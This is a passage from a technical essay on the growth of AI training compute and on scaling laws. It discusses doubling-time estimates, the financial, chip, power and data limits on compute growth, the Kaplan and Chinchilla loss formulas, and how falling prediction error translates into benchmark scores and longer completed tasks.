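He himself considered the reply that if human-level AI needs some fixed amount of computing, faster growth brings it closer, whatever the returns have been so far. But this requires a believable estimate of the threshold and a reason to think that reaching it would be nearly enough for human-level AI, and he doubted that anyone could supply both. Another possible reply is that nobody could measure AI's abilities precisely in 2018, so the news about compute might have justified a higher estimate of what AI had achieved.

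The trend ended almost immediately. Lyzhov (2021) reports in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the compute of the largest training run doubled about ten times from 2015 to 2018 but less than once from 2018 to 2021. By 2021, staying on trend would have taken an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3.

Carey and Garfinkel were right that such growth could not last, but the ceiling they described didn't cause the pause. Lyzhov put GPT-3's cost at $5–12 million, less than a thousandth of what Carey thought a company could afford. Probably no company yet had a product that would justify spending more. GPT-3 could still attempt a wide range of language tasks, though it used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which could play one game. The usefulness of the compute depended heavily on what people trained with it, and a total in petaflop/s-days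 doesn't measure that.

### Reconciling the estimates

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | 1959–2012 | about 2 years |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | more than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems | late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months |

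Estimates of the doubling time of training compute after 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues explained this range by identifying a second group of systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, that large companies trained with far more compute than everyone else used. Compute then grew separately in the two groups. A single trend line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is too steep because it includes the jump between the groups, while a line that starts at AlphaGo Zero looks flat because its first point is unusually high.

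The numbers roughly fit this account. At one doubling every 5.7 months, compute would have risen about 1,900-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The actual rise was about 160 times larger, which is within the hundredfold to thousandfold gap that Sevilla and colleagues estimated between the groups. But they initially chose the members of the upper group by judgement, had fewer than twenty of them, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

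Growth has been fast again since GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, or fivefold a year. Measured in doublings, that is 70% of the pace of OpenAI's tenfold a year. The largest known run, xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. This is 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, close to the compute for Carey's eighteen-year brain simulation. The industry reached that level about three years later than the old trend implied. Grok 4's total is also about 3,100 times AlphaGo Zero's. If compute had kept growing tenfold a year, the factor would have been over ten million.

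### Cheaper chips, more chips and longer runs

Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute since 2020, counted in doublings, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest. By Epoch AI's figures, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Their product, 5.2, matches the yearly growth in compute. The split is approximate because the chip figure covers only the period since 2023.

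The growth can also be split by what the money bought. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, Superintelligence's summary of research on leading AI supercomputers, reports that total performance grew 2.5-fold a year and the number of chips 1.6-fold, which means the speed of each chip grew about 1.6-fold. Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. Together, bigger machines and longer runs account for growth of 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 unexplained. Developers may have used a larger share of their biggest machines, or arithmetic with fewer digits, which chips can do faster. The supercomputer figures also include machines that never trained a leading language model.

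Longer training runs are likely to be the first of these sources to stop contributing to growth. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a company can do better by starting a shorter run later than by continuing an old one. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach that around 2027. If nothing replaced this source, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

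### The regressions of Thompson and colleagues

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) made the most detailed case that deep learning would become too expensive. It came out that July, a few weeks after GPT-3, and combined a theoretical argument with data from 1,058 research papers.

The theory gives a minimum for how fast compute must grow. Modern networks work best with more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to rise with the number of examples, *n*. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows at least as fast as *n*². Statistical theory also says that the error typically falls no faster than 1/√*n*. Cutting the error to a *k*-th therefore takes *k*² times the data and *k*⁴ times the compute. In the form used earlier for power laws, this is

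error ∝ *C*^(−1/4) at best,

so halving the error takes at least 16 times the compute.

To see how real systems compared, the researchers plotted the error of published ImageNet networks against the computation each needed for one picture, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope was −0.11, so the compute needed grows with about the ninth power of performance (the inverse of the error). Halving the error would take about 500 times the compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 128 to 15,000 times. For other tasks they had to use a rougher measure, the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. On this measure the power was about 8 for answering questions, 14 for ImageNet, and around 50 for object detection, translation and finding names in text. With a power of 50, halving the error takes about 10^15 times the compute, which makes it impossible in practice through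 computation alone.

They then projected the compute needed to cut ImageNet error to 5%. They must have meant the error on a single guess, since networks had been below 5% with five guesses since 2015. Even their more optimistic formula gave 100,000 times more compute, and they called the cost prohibitive. NoisyStudent, the leading network at the time, had trained on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for six days. At $6.50 an hour per chip, a public price that Carey had used for an earlier TPU, that training would cost about $0.9 million, and 100,000 times as much compute would cost over $90 billion.

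The factor of 100,000 depends heavily on which regression one uses. Reducing the error rate from NoisyStudent's 11.6% or so to 5% takes about 1,900 times the compute with the ninth power and about 130,000 times with the fourteenth. The higher powers may be partly a statistical effect, because random errors in the quantity on the horizontal axis make a fitted line too flat, and a flatter line here means a higher power. The rougher measure of compute did give the higher power for ImageNet, although it also measures something slightly different.

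The networks compared in the regressions also differ in design, data and how skillfully they were built, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet error. The regressions describe how networks that used more compute performed on average, which may differ from what a developer gains by enlarging one good design.

The forecast that nobody would pay for 5% error looks sound for ImageNet, but it failed for deep learning in general. On ImageNet, Google's CoCa network reached 9.0% error in 2022, and by then much of the field had moved on to other tests. Meanwhile, the compute of leading language models has grown 10,000-fold since 2020, and at the current rate it will pass 100,000-fold in about a year and a half. Companies paid for this growth because a language model is useful for many things, while a few points on an image benchmark are worth little. Better algorithms also helped,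 as Thompson and colleagues had said would be necessary. In their data, three years of algorithmic improvement had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

Writing in 2022 for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser similarly warned that the growth rate could not last because of training costs, the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of running very large jobs. They thought a slowdown might already have begun. Tenfold growth had ended by then, but the fivefold growth that replaced it has continued for more than four years since.

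### The limits in 2025 and 2026

The critics' case reappears in the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which Stanford University appoints a panel of experts every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the panel's main findings that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on data and compute, which shifts attention to models that reason for longer before they answer. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more. The panel still expects the next five years to bring as many surprises as the last five if the current pace holds.

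**Money.** The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that infrastructure spending by the five largest builders of data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) grows about 70% a year. Their operating cash flow grows about 23%, so spending was due to overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. At Amazon, the cash left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). The AI100 panel wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". The companies can borrow or sell shares, and Alphabet has raised $85 billion that way, but investors will eventually want a return.

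Analysts' forecasts collected by the investment company Vanguard show spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying level until 2030. If spending does level off, the computing power these companies buy each year will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year. But such forecasts have recently been far too low. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their figure for that year by half, from $485 billion to $730 billion. Carey's ceilings were also too low. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so one company now spends in about six months what he thought the richest firms could put into a single experiment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the hardware for the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion, which was Carey's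 ceiling for the US government.

**Chips.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Training compute can outgrow chip production for a while, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But if their computing grew fivefold a year and the world's 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, rising from a quarter to the whole in two years. After that, as Epoch AI points out, they could grow only as fast as total production.

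Longer reasoning is also subject to this limit because it uses the same chips. Demand for generated text already seems to be growing much faster than supply. But developers are getting more out of each chip. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

**Power.** AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as New York state uses at its peak, according to Quartz. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt. The supercomputer projected for 2030 would need nine gigawatts, nearly a third of the 2025 total. Local opposition is growing too, and in November 2026 American voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

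So far, none of this has stopped construction. Companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Current plans imply slower growth. Meta's Hyperion should have about 2.5 times the capacity of the current leader, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, by January 2028. Even counting only from November 2026, that is a doubling every 11 months, though the record could grow faster if someone else builds a larger site first.

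**Text.** *AI summer, data winter*, Data Stewards' commentary on Stanford's AI Index, cites some projections that developers will run out of high-quality human writing between 2026 and 2032. If model size and the amount of training text grow at the same rate, a fivefold yearly increase in compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text each year. At that rate, a stock ten times as large as the one developers now use would last less than three years, and doubling the stock would add only about ten months. The same AI Index also has evidence that the shortage is easing, which AI Info Trend's *2026 AI Index* attributes to better data selection and to synthetic data (text that models generate for training).

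Of these limits, chips and money seem the most likely to slow training in the next few years, because developers already want measurably more of both than the economy supplies. The evidence that they have slowed it so far is weak. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures still show fivefold growth, and Epoch expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

### What a slowdown would do to progress

Suppose returns are logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 10 points to some measure of performance. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the measure rises by 10 × log₁₀ *g* points a year.

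| Yearly growth in compute | Possible cause | Points per year | Years to gain 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The present trend | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 3.6-fold | Training runs stop getting longer | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 2.5-fold | Developers grow only as fast as chip production | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.5-fold | Spending stops growing and only chips improve | 1.8 | 5.7 |

If growth in compute fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, progress would slow by three-quarters. Compute would still rise almost sixtyfold in ten years, but this would bring only as much progress as two and a half years do at the present rate. Better algorithms would soften the slowdown to about half if they kept having the same effect as multiplying compute by ten every three years, as in the regression by Thompson and colleagues.

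## From training compute to prediction error

The link from compute to prediction error is the best measured in the chain. A language model's loss is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so a loss of 4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 55, and a loss of 2 to about 7.4. Most experiments before 2017 varied a resource by a factor of a few hundred or less. By 2020, researchers were fitting scaling laws over a hundred-million-fold range.

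### Power laws in four fields

For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks on random samples of a dataset, each about twice as large as the one before. They searched for the best network size for each sample, whereas Baidu's earlier speech experiment had kept the size fixed. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields they tested, the error followed a power law in the amount of data.

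| Task and measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling pictures, five guesses | 0.49 | 4 times |
| Labelling pictures, one guess | 0.31 | 9 times |
| Speech, characters wrong | 0.30 | 10 times |
| German–English translation, tokens wrong | 0.13 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character, loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word, loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

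Theorists had derived exponents of 0.5 or 1, but almost all measured exponents were much lower. Better methods lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. For example, two quite different designs for word prediction had almost the same exponent. In character prediction, a different training procedure cut the loss by about 5%. At the exponent for that task, training on about 70% more text would give the same improvement, regardless of the starting amount.

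Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to have three parts. With very little data, a network can only guess. With more data, its error falls as a power law, and it finally levels off at a minimum that more data cannot reduce. They had not reached that minimum on any real task.

### A million times the compute

OpenAI's Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of compute directly. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed

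*L* = *k* × *C*^(−*a*), with *a* ≈ 0.050.

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, and *k*, the loss after one petaflop/s-day, is about 2.66. The formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The network's shape hardly mattered, since a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

To halve the loss, the compute must grow by a factor *x* for which *x*^(−0.05) = ½, so

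*x* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000.

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times the compute. Ten times the compute lowers it by only 11%. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, a millionfold increase takes more than eight and a half years. For image networks, Thompson and colleagues estimated by regression that halving the error takes about 500 times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but they knew it eventually had to, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their formulas also conflicted at larger scales. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss their data formula allowed. They estimated that this happened at a loss of about 1.7, and warned that the compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

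### Chinchilla's formula and its correction

DeepMind's Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included the minimum in the formula. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training text. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, and *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

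In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants were wrong. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406 | 482 |
| *α* | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 |
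| *β* | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The published formula implied that the best use of compute was to train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods and the refit implied about 20. The published margin of error was also far too small. A margin that small would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed that the cause was the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up and so stopped before it had found the best constants. Rounding added to the error, because writing *β* as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the text term by about 13%.

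The correction makes a large difference to forecasts. DeepMind used its results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original constants put Chinchilla's loss 0.23 above the floor, while the refit puts it 0.16 above. The original estimate of how much loss further scaling could remove is therefore almost 50% higher than the refit's, even though the two fits use largely the same experiments.

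### What the floor does to an extrapolation

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. If developers choose the best combination of *N* and *D* for each budget, Chinchilla's formula reduces to

*L* = *E* + *K* × *C*^(−*κ*), with *κ* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*) ≈ 0.178

for the refitted constants. *K* is another constant. Halving the excess loss, the part above the floor, takes about 49 times the compute. This sounds much better than Kaplan's factor of a million, but it refers to a smaller quantity. Chinchilla's total loss was about 1.97, and no amount of compute could halve it, because the floor is at 1.82.

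The table compares the two formulas.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan, no floor | Refitted Chinchilla, with floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.55 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.88 |
| 10^28 | 1.05 | 1.85 |

Up to 10^22 operations, the two formulas differ by 5% or less. This is partly luck, because the two teams used different text and split it into tokens differently. By 10^26 operations, which is less than the largest known training run, the formula without a floor gives a loss 30% lower. The LessWrong post *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* pointed out this divergence two months after DeepMind announced Chinchilla, and described it as largely unnoticed. Someone with data only up to 10^22 operations could hardly have chosen between the formulas by their fit.

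The two exponents also contradict each other less than they seem to. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) used Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial results for models as small as Kaplan's. It then fitted a power law without a floor to those results, counting parameters and compute as Kaplan had, and got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069. These are close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for the number of examples processed at once. A curve with a fairly steep exponent and a floor can therefore look like a very shallow curve without a floor.

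With compute growing fivefold a year, Chinchilla's formula predicts that the excess loss will fall by about 25% a year, halving every 2.4 years. Progress is then exponential over time, even though the returns to compute are strongly sublinear.

### Dividing compute between size and text

The two papers gave developers different advice. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's results called for a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. Developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022, and most of the largest models trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but divided it differently. The refitted formula gives these losses for the two models:

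| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

At the best split, matching Gopher's loss would have taken only about half of Gopher's compute, so the difference is larger than it looks. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on nearly every test DeepMind tried. Chinchilla was a real test of extrapolation, because it took about 200 times as much compute as the 3 × 10^21 operations that one of DeepMind's three methods had used at most. Still, Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale.

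Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with Kaplan about the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. At an exponent of 0.5, model size and the amount of training text grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the changes to the weights are at each stage of training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs, reproducing Kaplan's method and then correcting one choice at a time.

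| Training method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when learning rates start low | 0.60 |
| Match the later fall in learning rate to the length of training | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, without that fall | 0.50 |

DeepMind's explanation accounts for only the small step from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final result didn't depend on it. The largest single cause was that Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and mark their positions out of their count. These are a negligible share of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters, so leaving them out distorted the trend among small models. Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion from the published formulas alone.

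A moderately wrong split between model size and training text raises the loss only slightly. By the refitted formula, a model half the best size that trains on twice the text has a loss 0.3% higher. It also costs half as much to run. For this reason, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The rule of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out running costs.

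Lilian Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* (June 2026) describes this division of compute between model size and data as the core of scaling laws. The laws suit that purpose well because a developer needs to predict only the next model and can tolerate a small error. A long-range forecast depends much more on the exact exponents and the floor. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed published scaling laws and found that the laws differ even on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change the answer. Newer formulas may do better, and *Predictable Scale (Part II)* reports that its formula, Farseer, fits and extrapolates better than Chinchilla's. Other designs need their own measurements. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), models that use only some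 of their parameters for each token, look up documents or handle several kinds of data often depart from the standard laws.

### When text runs short

Increasing model size and training text in equal proportion requires a great deal of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that making the best use of compute would require about 21 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters and 216 trillion for one with ten trillion. If a developer spent Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations entirely on learning to predict text, at 20 tokens per parameter, the run would need about 41 trillion tokens.

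If the supply of text stops growing, the loss in Chinchilla's formula cannot fall below *E* + *B*/*D*^*β*, because a larger model reduces only the size term. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that limit is about 0.075 above *E*, so an infinitely large model trained on the same text would keep almost half of Chinchilla's excess loss. Near this limit, extra compute reduces loss much less than the power law predicts.

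Developers can train on the same text several times, but each repetition helps less than the last. *Scaling Laws*, a set of online notes, describes work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that this decline is predictable. Eventually, using compute for a larger model helps more than another pass through the data. Better text can also partly make up for having less of it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which higher-quality data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's formula leaves out both effects because it assumes that the model sees each piece of text once and that the quality of the text stays the same.

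### Why the curve might be a power law

Nobody has fully explained why the total loss should have this form, and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the reason as unclear. The proposed explanations matter for forecasting because they differ on when the curve should bend.

One explanation is geometric. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the exponent might be very roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) cites a more exact account based on the data's dimension, the number of independent ways examples vary. In *d* dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^*d* times as many examples. If a network fills the gaps with straight lines, its error is proportional to the square of that distance, so a squared-error loss is proportional to the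 fourth power. The loss therefore falls as a power law in the amount of data, with exponent 4/*d*.

This explains why language, which varies in many ways, has low exponents. The explanation is hard to test because estimates of the number of dimensions differ widely. Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095 implies 42, while the refitted *β* of 0.366 implies 11. On this account, the curve should continue until the examples are so close together that the only error left comes from unpredictable detail. That remaining error is the floor *E*.

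A second explanation, from Michaud and colleagues, treats prediction as a collection of separate skills, a few common and most rare. They assume that the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*), and that a model learns the common skills first. Once it has learned *n* skills, the loss from the missing ones is proportional to 1/*n*^*a*. The smooth curve is then the sum of many sudden improvements. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its size, *α* equals *a*. A model also needs enough examples of each skill to learn it, so learning *n* skills takes an amount of text proportional to *n*^(1+*a*), which gives *β* = *a*/(1+*a*).

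With *α* at 0.34, this predicts a *β* of about 0.25, fairly close to DeepMind's original 0.285. The refitted value of 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, is much too high to fit that prediction. An error in a fitting program had made the theory, at least in this simple form, look better than it should. If the theory is right, the curve should bend when the next skills are too rare to appear in the available text, though new text containing them could postpone the bend.

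Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes the size term to interference between features inside the network. A model has to represent many more features than its layers have units, so features share units and interfere with each other, which adds a loss proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is layer width. If width and depth grow together, the number of parameters grows as *m*³, so the exponent for model size should be one third, close to both fitted values of *α*, 0.339 and 0.348. By this reasoning, the size term should shrink faster once layers are wide enough to give most features their own units.

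Predicting an exponent before training anything would be better still. The online notes *scaling laws* describe a 2026 formula by Cagnetta and colleagues for deriving the data exponent from two statistics of the text, including how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer.

None of this settles where the floor is. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the theories of the time explained the slope but not why the error levels off. There is also some evidence that the trend bends. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in the line of lowest loss against compute, so small models gave different projections from large ones. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2026), Yan, Wei and colleagues split the loss into three components and found that only one follows a reliable power law. That component's share of the loss shrinks as models grow,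 which is their explanation for why the usual law breaks down at large scales. A fixed floor would also make the reducible part a shrinking share of the total, so a bend in the total loss does not by itself mean that the reducible part has stopped following a power law.

### Repeated doublings of efficiency

Returns to compute are strongly sublinear when measured by loss, and they have been regular over about eight orders of magnitude. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such poor returns will stop progress fairly soon, unless AI speeds up its own research or developers find another way to scale. Kaplan and colleagues also described diminishing returns, but thought that small improvements in loss might hide large changes in ability.

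Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, draws a practical conclusion. Lu interprets the *C* in scaling laws as "logical compute", the arithmetic that a plain version of the model would need, however engineers carry it out. The energy required is this amount divided by the efficiency of the chips, software and model design. With a fixed yearly energy budget and constant efficiency, total compute grows only linearly, so each year adds a smaller proportion than the last. If efficiency doubles *r* times a year, the share of the initial excess loss that remains after *t* years is

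(1 + (2^(*rt*) − 1)/(*r* × ln 2))^(−*κ*).

Lu uses 0.063 for *κ*. This is an odd choice, because the formula has a floor and 0.063 is typical of fits without one. The table also gives results for 0.178, the refitted Chinchilla value.

| Efficiency | Total compute after ten years | Excess loss left, *κ* = 0.063 | Excess loss left, *κ* = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 11 times | 86% | 65% |
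| Doubles every two years | 90 times | 75% | 45% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 350 times | 69% | 35% |

Efficiency matters in both columns, but ten years of doublings remove more than half of the excess loss with the more suitable exponent, compared with about a quarter with the other. Lu's argument covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He expects something similar for reinforcement learning, though researchers have not agreed on a formula for it.

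The word "requires" is too strong for recent history, because Lu assumes a constant budget and developers have moved along the curve mostly by spending more. His conclusion becomes correct once spending levels off. If compute then grew only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year, the excess loss would fall by 7% a year instead of 25%.

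## From prediction error to what models can do

Halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute, so progress measured by loss is slow. People who use a model care more about whether it answers a question correctly or finishes a job. These abilities can improve much faster than the loss, because an answer or a job usually needs many predictions in a row to be right.

### Benchmark scores and sudden jumps

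Most benchmark scores run from 0 to 100%. They tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The score stays near zero, or near the level of guessing, while the test is too hard, then climbs steeply and flattens out near the top.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derived this shape from the loss. If *L* is the excess loss, a model produces the right token with a probability of about e^(−*L*). An answer of *T* tokens is right only if every token is right, so

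accuracy ≈ e^(−*L* × *T*).

Because *L* falls as a power law in compute, this formula gives an S-curve. Near the top, the share of wrong answers is about *L* × *T*, so halving the remaining errors takes the same increase in compute as halving the excess loss. Fogelson and colleagues put this increase at about 90-fold, which matches DeepMind's original constants rather than the refitted ones.

Researchers have disagreed about the lower bend of the S-curve. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed dozens of "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then did far better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

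Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Many tests give no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit. The table shows the effect of this scoring on ten-token answers, assuming mistakes are independent.

| Tokens right | Answers completely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the second column would think the model had learned nothing for a long time and then suddenly mastered the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

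This objection doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, even if one was larger and another had trained on more text. On some tests, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with scoring rules that gave partial credit.

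Schaeffer's explanation is also of limited help to forecasters. People who need a sum want all of its digits to be right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A smoother measure gives advance warning only if someone has found it and applied it to small models before the jump. Shakirov had the same difficulty in 2016, when he expected reasoning to appear at some low perplexity but could not say which. A score near zero on a task is therefore weak evidence that models are far from being able to do it.

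### Long tasks and small errors

The length of the tasks a model can complete has no upper limit, unlike a test score. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the model fails at each step with probability *ε*, and a single failure ruins the whole task. If the failures are independent, the model completes the task with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Setting this to one half gives

*n* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ ln 2 / *ε*.

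With a 1% error rate per step, the model completes 69-step tasks half the time. At 0.5%, that length rises to 138 steps, and at 0.1%, to 693. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of the tasks the model can do, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, *ε* = *k* × *C*^(−*a*), the length becomes

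*n* ≈ (ln 2 / *k*) × *C*^*a*.

When *a* is below one, these returns are sublinear. But if compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the length still grows exponentially, by a factor of *g*^*a* a year. For example, suppose step errors fall as fast as Chinchilla's excess loss, with *a* = 0.178, and compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The length then rises by a third each year and doubles every 2.4 years.

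Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and tested part of it. To separate carrying out a plan from knowing what to do, they gave each model the plan and all the necessary facts, so it only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones made almost no mistakes on a single turn.

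The same experiment showed that errors are not independent. The models made more mistakes as the task went on, partly because their input included their earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering greatly reduced it.

If a model's error rate rises during a task, this can cancel most of the benefit of a lower starting error rate. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. The model then has a 50% chance of completing about 29 steps, compared with 69 if the rate stayed at 1%. Halving the starting rate to 0.5% raises the 29 steps only to about 33, compared with 138 if the rate stayed at 0.5%.

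The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every mistake as final. If a model with a 1% error rate per step corrects nine of every ten mistakes, its rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1%, and the task length rises from 69 steps to 693 without any change in the loss. Programming tools make such corrections easier, since a model can run its code and see whether it works.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If more than half of all long projects contain a step that the model cannot do, it will never complete half of them, however reliable it becomes at the other steps. The formula is therefore good for explaining how small gains in accuracy can let a model complete much longer projects, but poor for predicting how long those projects can be in a particular kind of work.

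### A common scale for benchmarks

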